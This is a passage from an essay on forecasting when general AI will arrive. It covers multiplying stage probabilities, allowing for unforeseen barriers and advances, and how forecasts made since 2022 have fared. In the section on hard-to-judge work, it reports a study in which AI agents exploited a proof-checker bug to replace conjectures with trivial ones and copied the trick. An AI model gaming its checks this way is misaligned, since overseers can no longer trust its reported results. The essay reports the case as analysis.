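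| Severe depressions do not | 95% |

The first five multiply to about 1.1% and the last five to about 38%, so the total is 0.4%.

Multiplying the probabilities of many steps quickly gives a low total. Ten steps at 90% each give 35%, ten at 80% give 11%, and ten at 60% give 0.6%. The total also depends on how many steps the forecaster divides the problem into. Someone who splits one 60% step into two equally likely steps has to give each about 77% to keep the same total, because 0.77 × 0.77 ≈ 0.6. Most people would be tempted to give each 60% again, which would cut the total by 40% for no reason.

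Critics call this mistake the multiple-stage fallacy: giving every stage a moderate probability while forgetting that success at the early stages makes the later ones likelier, and that there may be other ways to reach the goal. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* allows for the strong correlations between AI progress, running costs and chip production, according to its authors' replies to the first criticism on the Effective Altruism Forum. Its 46% for chips and power assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded, and would otherwise have been much lower.

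Their answer about other routes was weaker. They asked critics to name any they had missed, and critics could. One commenter on the same forum post pointed out that the estimate gave less than a 10% chance to AI learning in parallel from many copies at once, although developers already train it this way. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thought the biggest disagreement was over automated research, which he expected to shorten timelines radically. Even if critics had named no other routes, that would have been weak evidence that none existed. The problem of unconceived alternatives arises again here, this time for ways to succeed.

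One extra route can outweigh the whole list. Suppose there is a 30% chance that AI automates most research well before 2043, and a 50% chance that it then solves all five technical problems in time. With the same 38% for avoiding derailment, this route alone contributes

0.3 × 0.5 × 0.38 ≈ 6%

or about fourteen times the original total. The two percentages are invented, but the idea behind them no longer looks remote now that AI is speeding up research at the laboratories.

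Adding an unlisted obstacle would make almost no difference by comparison. An eleventh step, "nothing else goes wrong", with a probability of 90% would lower the total from 0.4% to 0.36%. An estimate near zero is very sensitive to missing routes but barely affected by missing obstacles. The reverse is true of a forecast of 90% by some date.

An error in a single step can matter as much as a model's structure. In the response to titotal, Kokotajlo recalled that Sanders's median estimate for the computation needed to run transformative AI was 8 to 10 orders of magnitude above what GPT-4 used, which he thought was far too high. That estimate bears directly on the 16% probability for running costs, the lowest in the table.

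Sanders later offered a rough guess of 3% by 2053, and the essay gives 41% by 2100. He thought AGI was much more likely by 2043 without the contest's conditions on cost and physical work. He expected the yearly chance of transformative AGI to rise and eventually fall, because a long wait would suggest that some ingredient was missing and hard to get. An unforeseen barrier can therefore affect the forecast through the passage of time, as it does in Davidson's semi-informative priors.

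### How far a barrier moves a forecast

A complete distribution makes it easier to judge how much to adjust a forecast for unknown obstacles. Suppose a model gives a 50% chance of general AI by 2029, 80% by 2032 and 90% by 2036. A forecaster then assigns probability b to a barrier that the model omits and that would block general AI until after 2040. Each of the model's probabilities for dates before 2040 is multiplied by 1 − b. If b is 20%, the figures become 40%, 64% and 72%.

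The new median is the date at which the original model's cumulative probability reaches 0.5 / (1 − b). For b = 20%, that is 62.5%, which linear interpolation between 2029 and 2032 places in early 2030.

| Chance of the barrier (b) | By 2029 | By 2032 | By 2036 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 80% | 90% | 2029 |
| 10% | 45% | 72% | 81% | 2029 |
| 20% | 40% | 64% | 72% | about 2030 |
| 40% | 30% | 48% | 54% | about 2033 |
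| More than 50% | under 25% | under 40% | under 45% | after 2040 |

As the probability of a barrier, b, rises, the median hardly moves at first and then moves very fast. Raising b from zero to 20% delays the median by about a year, and raising it from 20% to 40% delays it by three more. At about 44% the median is 2036, and above 50% it cannot come before 2040, because the forecaster then thinks a barrier is more likely than not. Setting b at 5%, close to the ten-year figure that Lindy's rule suggested for unforeseen barriers alone, delays the median by about three months.

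The possibility of a barrier affects the late end of the distribution far more. The original model reaches 90% in 2036, but with b at 20% it stays below 80% until the barrier ends. The date by which general AI is 90% likely then depends almost entirely on how long the barrier lasts, which the model cannot estimate. Lifland's December 2025 adjustment similarly added a year and a half to the median and 23 years to the 90th percentile.

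Moving the whole distribution about a year and a quarter later would give the same median, and many people would read an adjustment "from 2029 to 2030" that way. The shifted distribution still gives an 80% probability by 2033 and 90% by 2037, whereas the distribution with a barrier gives only about 73% by 2037. A company borrowing money for ten years would plan very differently under the two, so publishing only the adjusted median leaves out much of what it needs.

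An allowance for unforeseen advances changes the picture again. Suppose there is a 20% chance of an advance that would make general AI 80% likely by 2029, 95% by 2032 and 99% by 2036, along with the 20% chance of a barrier. The remaining 60% stays with the model, so the chance by 2029 is

0.6 × 50% + 0.2 × 0 + 0.2 × 80% = 46%

and the same sum gives 67% by 2032 and 74% by 2036. The median returns to the second half of 2029, more than half of the way back to where it began, but the chance that general AI has still not arrived by 2036 stays at about 26%, compared with 10% in the original model. Kokotajlo's choice in December 2025, to keep the median and widen both ends, is roughly what a forecaster should do who takes both possibilities seriously and cannot say which is likelier.

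## Predicted obstacles and missed forecasts since 2022

Forecasters have to guess how much to allow for obstacles that nobody has named, but they can check whether the named ones stopped progress. Critics and developers have described many possible obstacles on the current path since 2022, and enough time has passed to judge most of them.

In a survey for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), published in March 2025, 76% of 475 respondents thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce general AI, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics. The researchers who ran the survey listed weaknesses of current systems, including poor long-term planning, no continual learning and no structured memory of particular events.

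Genewein and colleagues give a longer list in their 2026 report. The list covers the path from general AI to superintelligence, but most of its seven bottlenecks could appear before general AI. The seven are too little data, too little money or energy, limits of neural networks themselves, research that gets harder as the easy discoveries run out, an inability to form new concepts, a lack of good tests, and deliberate slowdown. Genewein and colleagues pair each with something that might counter it and say the list is incomplete. They find it hard to tell which bottlenecks would stop progress for years and which would only slow it.

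The table shows the status of six obstacles in late 2026. "Overcome" means developers removed the obstacle, and "bypassed" means it remains but they found another way to make progress.

| Obstacle | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Shortage of training data | Bypassed |
| Diminishing returns to larger training runs | Bypassed |
| Unreliability on long tasks | Overcome for well-specified software tasks, unclear for other work |
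| No new ideas in mathematics | Overcome for proofs, unclear for posing new questions |
| Learning on the job | Standing |
| Judging the work of very capable AI | Standing, and more pressing than before |

### Training data and larger training runs

Language models first learn to predict text, in a stage called pretraining. Their need for new text is growing faster than people can write it, and Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that the supply could run out this decade. The models' own output looked like a poor substitute because, in experiments, models repeatedly trained on it stopped improving or got worse.

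Researchers had more success when they selected which model outputs to train on. A model can use extra computing power to produce and check many answers to a question, and developers can train its successor on the best ones. The game-playing program AlphaZero improved in a similar way, by learning from its own searches.

In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describes a study he helped fund. The study compared public training datasets and network designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that the datasets explained more of the improvement in pretraining, mostly because researchers had found better ways to filter and generate text. The study could not cover the leading laboratories' private data, but it suggests that better text made up for much of the shortage of new text.

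Developers also got around the diminishing returns that Ilya Sutskever warned of in late 2024. Genewein and colleagues report that over the past year the later stages of training, often reinforcement learning on artificial tasks, have begun to use as much computing power as pretraining, or even more.

In 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?* (March 2025), the writer Benjamin Todd listed four drivers of AI progress: pretraining, reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and software for agents. He expected all four to continue until at least 2028. Todd found in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) that they had all continued so far.

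This makes the AAAI respondents' doubts hard to score. Genewein and colleagues agree with them that pretraining alone would never produce general AI. But if "current approaches" meant the methods of early 2025, developers have already added to them, and if the phrase includes later additions, nobody will know for years whether the respondents were right. Even if the respondents were right that something was missing, they could still be wrong about how long developers would need to find it.

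Money and electricity are still expected to limit the current path from around 2030. In a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), Patel pointed out that the computing power used to train leading models had grown more than fourfold a year and could not keep growing that fast after 2030. He expected the yearly chance of general AI to fall sharply after that. The slowdown would be a shortage of inputs rather than a barrier, but it means any missing ingredient would be easiest to find in the few years before then.

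### Long tasks

Progress on long software tasks has been faster than nearly everyone forecast. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) describes a spring 2026 survey by the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which polls AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting world events. The survey asked them about METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate. The best model's time horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes.

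The experts also gave 2030 as the median date for an 80% horizon of eight hours. By Naam's conversion of benchmark scores, the best models had passed that mark by September 2026. The obstacle has largely gone for tidy tasks, but its size in ordinary work remains in dispute because Naam estimates a far shorter horizon for OpenAI's internal work.

Patel's essay gave reasons to expect AI to be slow to learn to use a computer as an office worker does. An AI may have to work for two hours before anybody can tell whether it succeeded, and there is no stock of recorded computer use to train on comparable to the stock of text. Models have since beaten forecasts on OSWorld, a test of simple jobs such as adding page numbers to a document. The best score rose from 24.5% to 72.6% during 2025, while the median forecast from informed volunteers was 60%. Patel's own test was much harder. He gave even odds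 that by 2028 an AI would be able to do a small business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing people for missing receipts.

### New ideas in mathematics

In December 2024 more than 1,000 AI researchers answered a survey about when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Their median date was about 2054. Todd, who reports the survey, had put the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 at 7%. When Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted rapid progress in July 2025, the critic Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that in November 2025 the median expert on the panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium problem by 2040.

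In September 2026 an OpenAI system solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours, showing that the equations of fluid flow can break down under an outside force. The researchers surveyed in December 2024 had expected this to take about 29 years, but it took 21 months. Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude in November.

Patel (2026) recalls in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that in 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. About two years before the Navier–Stokes result, he asked Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, why models that knew so much never connected ideas from different fields to make a discovery. This was a common criticism, and many people took the failure as a sign that the method had a limit.

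Part of the criticism still holds. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that AI can increasingly prove theorems, but that there is very little evidence it can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel agrees that progress has been fastest in the parts of mathematics that are easiest to check, such as finding counterexamples.

Genewein and colleagues call a deeper version of this worry the abstraction barrier. They imagine a model trained on as much text as today's models, but with only the science known before Newton. They think it highly improbable that such a model could reason its way to general relativity, because it would lack the concepts of calculus and universal gravitation. In their view, models inherit concepts that people took centuries to extract from experience, so rapid gains on tests might reflect mastery of existing ideas.

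Nobody has run this experiment at the necessary scale, so its outcome is unknown. The test is also demanding, since no single person went from pre-Newtonian science to general relativity either. Still, the abstraction barrier is a good example of a named obstacle that success at proofs does not remove. Patel replies that developers may not need to remove it, because AI solved a Millennium problem without any proven talent for asking deep questions.

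### Learning on the job

In June 2025 Patel thought the lack of continual learning was the main thing holding AI back at work. He compared using a language model to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student written notes. His human editor gets better by noticing many small things. A model may learn his preferences during a session, but it loses them when the session ends. He gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as easily as a person does, for any white-collar work.

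A member of the *AI 2027* team replied that this was almost their only disagreement. His median for flexible learning was the end of 2028, because he expected AI to speed up research once it could take over coding. A problem that seemed likely to take until 2032 might then be solved in months. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, answered that people and AI differed in degree. He said AI systems were worse at judging whether they had done something well and learned less from each attempt, but were improving at both.

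As of November 2026, continual learning remains an obstacle. Patel says that a model able to solve Millennium problems still cannot be his video editor. Genewein and colleagues also describe continual learning as a large open problem, but one that a great many researchers are working on within the present approach. Its absence has not slowed progress on tasks that a model can start from scratch, so nobody could have discovered its importance from benchmark scores.

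### Patel's change of view and Erdil's longer estimate

Early in 2026, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030, possibly as early as 2027. He changed his mind even though the obstacle he had emphasised remained.

He now thinks AI research resembles the kind of mathematics AI already excels at. A laboratory wants methods that train better models, and it can measure whether a method works without understanding why. Proving one conjecture after another adds less to mathematics, where people mainly want new concepts and theories. Patel's friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, says people could have invented the transformer two years earlier by combining existing ideas. If so, a persistent search through untried combinations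 of known ideas might find advances.

Patel also cites evidence from inside the companies. The top tenth of OpenAI's researchers by AI use went from using about $1,000 worth of its coding agents a day at the start of the summer of 2026 to more than $7,000 by the end of August. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. These figures measure how much the companies rely on AI, but spending on agents could grow faster than their contribution.

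Cindy Wu, a critic, objected that Patel had skipped the hard part, which is turning a vague idea such as "general intelligence" into a measure that AI cannot cheat, before AI can improve results on it. Patel answered that researchers already have several such measures, including how well a model predicts text it has not seen and how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. He added that methods developed on one measure often help with others, as when the transformer, designed for translation, also worked for images. This answer is reasonable for research on training methods but weaker for skills that appear only over months, because a laboratory would have to wait months for each measurement.

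In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, puts the chance that AI will surpass every human expert before 2029 at about 20%, whereas Daniel Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Erdil's median forecast for full automation is 2040. He doubts that better AI could produce enormous progress with roughly fixed computing power and data, and thinks the evidence for such a feedback loop is too limited to make it likely.

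Someone who accepted a 50% forecast but also saw a 60% chance of a barrier would arrive at Erdil's 20%. But Erdil bases his figure on a specific bottleneck he foresees, not on an allowance for the unknown, so researchers can gather evidence about that bottleneck. Keeping up the historical pace of improvement in computer chips takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. Genewein and colleagues estimate that if the computing power available for digital researchers grew tenfold a year, it would take little more than a year to run 18 times as many of them. They add that even digital researchers have to wait for experimental results, which is close to Erdil's point.

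### Work that is hard to judge

Developers can train a model only if they can tell better work from worse. Genewein and colleagues warn that strong AI systems quickly exhaust existing tests and exploit their flaws. They describe a 2026 study in which AI agents had to prove increasingly hard conjectures for a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and others soon copied the trick. Some agents reported the cheating and eventually refused to take part, but they had no way to stop it.

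This difficulty grows as AI improves. People can check a model's work while it is worse than their own. Once it is better, developers have to rely more on automatic tests, and the model also gets better at finding what those tests miss. An obstacle of this kind could stay minor through years of rapid progress and then become serious.

Alignment problems have already delayed at least one model. In September 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* that OpenAI had abandoned the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it fell short in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. OpenAI released a successor in November, so customers waited about a month longer. It is unclear whether longer delays will follow. If a laboratory cannot trust its AI systems that do research, people have to spend time checking their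 work, which would limit how much the systems speed up research.

People had described these problems well before 2022, so they count as foreseen. Most timeline forecasts at the time focused much more on whether computing power and data would keep growing than on whether a company would be willing to use what it had built.

### Forecasts that were too slow

The best-documented forecasts from 2022 come from a tournament in which 169 experts and superforecasters answered 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the results for the 38 questions settled so far. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts 8.6%. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. On three other AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes probabilities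 of 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1%.

The four surprises were clearly not independent, because anyone who underestimated how fast language models were improving would have missed all four. If they had been independent, the chance of all four would have been about 1 in 32,000. They were closer to one large mistake than to four, so they are weaker evidence of how often forecasters are surprised than the number of misses suggests.

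Todd found the same tendency when he scored the past 18 months. He had forecast a score of 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems with answers that a computer can check. He was more optimistic than most of the LEAP panel. The best score was already 40% by the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026.

| Forecast | Expected | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold by 2025 (superforecasters, 2022) | 2.3% chance | Gold standard in July 2025 |
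| A famous open problem in mathematics (AI researchers, 2024) | About 2054 | September 2026 |
| FrontierMath at the end of 2026 (Todd, 2025) | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, at the end of 2026 (Todd, 2025) | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

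Todd traces his mistakes to two causes. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also assumed that benchmark scores would rise in equal steps. If a score rises from 2% to 4% and keeps doubling, it reaches 32% after three more rounds, but someone who adds two points each time expects only 10%.

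The faster trend was already visible in both cases, so neither mistake involved a discovery that nobody could have imagined. Simple extrapolation would have done better. Individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament also failed to beat a formula that extended the current trend, although the Forecasting Research Institute notes that many questions concerned things that change slowly. The median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's but still didn't clearly beat the formula.

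The surprise in mathematics was different. Todd expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and producing original insights, so a forecaster who predicted the FrontierMath score exactly might still have missed the proofs that followed. The surprise is the best recent evidence that unforeseen advances happen on the current path. Forecasters may again have missed part of it by ignoring a trend, but there was no trend in solved Millennium problems to extend.

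### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* shows a much more balanced record. It covers 421 people, mostly volunteers with some experience in AI, half of whom expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. At the start of 2025, they forecast that the best FrontierMath score would reach 40% by the end of the year, and it reached 40.7%. On METR's RE-Bench they forecast 1.1, and the result was 1.13. They were too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, where they expected 88% and the best model reached 80.9%.

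Forecasters also expected 2% of Americans to call technology the country's most important problem, about three times the actual share, but underestimated AI companies' revenue by almost half. Benchmark scores were evidently easier to forecast than AI's effects on the world.

Todd judges that company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Things they said would happen within six months tended to take six to 18 months. He estimates that events have moved at 70–90% of the pace in *AI 2027*, which makes the scenario one of the more accurate forecasts, though it was too fast overall. But its revenue figure was too low. It had the leading company earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's rate was about $65 billion. Todd's own revenue forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may prove too high. He and most other forecasters correctly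 expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

The same forecasters from the 2022 tournament were far too optimistic about two technologies outside AI. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They expected machines to remove 320,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, but the total was about 10,000. Experts in the field were even further off on both. These forecasters could have named plenty of obstacles to cheap hydrogen and large-scale carbon capture, but they seem to have given those obstacles too little weight.

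Long-range expert forecasts have moved less than the short-range misses might suggest. In the 2023 survey reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues), the median forecast for machines outperforming people at every task was 2047, with a 10% chance by 2027. In spring 2026, LEAP's experts thought general AI was 80% likely to arrive before 2100 and, if it did, still gave 2050 as their median year, which implies about a 40% chance by 2050. Their definition required a commercial system to outdo 90% of professionals on nearly all non-physical work in every occupation, at no more than five times the human cost, and most of the panel had to agree that such a system existed.

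The experts may be underestimating the pace of progress again. But someone can accept that benchmarks will keep rising quickly and still expect general AI to be decades away, if benchmarks are a poor guide to real work. Epoch AI identifies this as the crucial difference between Lifland and Erdil. People who expected very capable machines by 2030 and people who expected them later did about equally well on the 2025 questions. Benchmark forecasting has so far given little reason to prefer either group's dates or views on whether there is a barrier ahead. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-range questions also had no consistent link to beliefs about risks over the rest of the century.

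### From named obstacles to unnamed ones

Naming an obstacle helps people remove it. Once researchers had described the shortage of text, laboratories could pay people to work on it, and companies could sell them data. An obstacle that nobody has described doesn't get this attention until it starts to cause problems. A high rate of success against named obstacles is therefore a biased guide to how well researchers will handle the others.

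The evidence is also weak because the named obstacles might well have been overcome even if a hidden barrier lay further along. Suppose the chance of overcoming them was 95% with no hidden barrier and 80% with one. Overcoming them would then lower a 20% chance of a hidden barrier only to about 17%. For the evidence to be much stronger, a hidden barrier would have to make overcoming those obstacles unlikely.

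The record is more informative about how quickly developers recover from setbacks, as they did when pretraining alone began to disappoint. The earlier estimate of about 11% for an unforeseen barrier assumed a 40% chance that a serious obstacle would go unsolved for years. Halving that 40% because of this record would lower the estimate to about 5%. That would be generous to developers, since the record covers only about four years and they have not solved learning on the job in that time.

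Forecasters should also allow more for unforeseen advances, and the mathematics results alone would justify this. How much more depends on their starting forecast. In the original article, Todd observed that new drivers of progress had appeared every couple of years, and an extrapolated trend already includes advances at that rate. A forecaster who assumed a return to the slower pre-2024 trend therefore needs to correct much more than one who extended the recent data.

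Unforeseen advances are easier to notice than unforeseen barriers. An advance raises a benchmark score within weeks, and anyone can compare that score with the forecast. A barrier would go unnoticed while progress continued elsewhere, especially if it affected only work that takes months or years. A list of surprises since 2022 would therefore consist mostly of advances, even if barriers were equally common.
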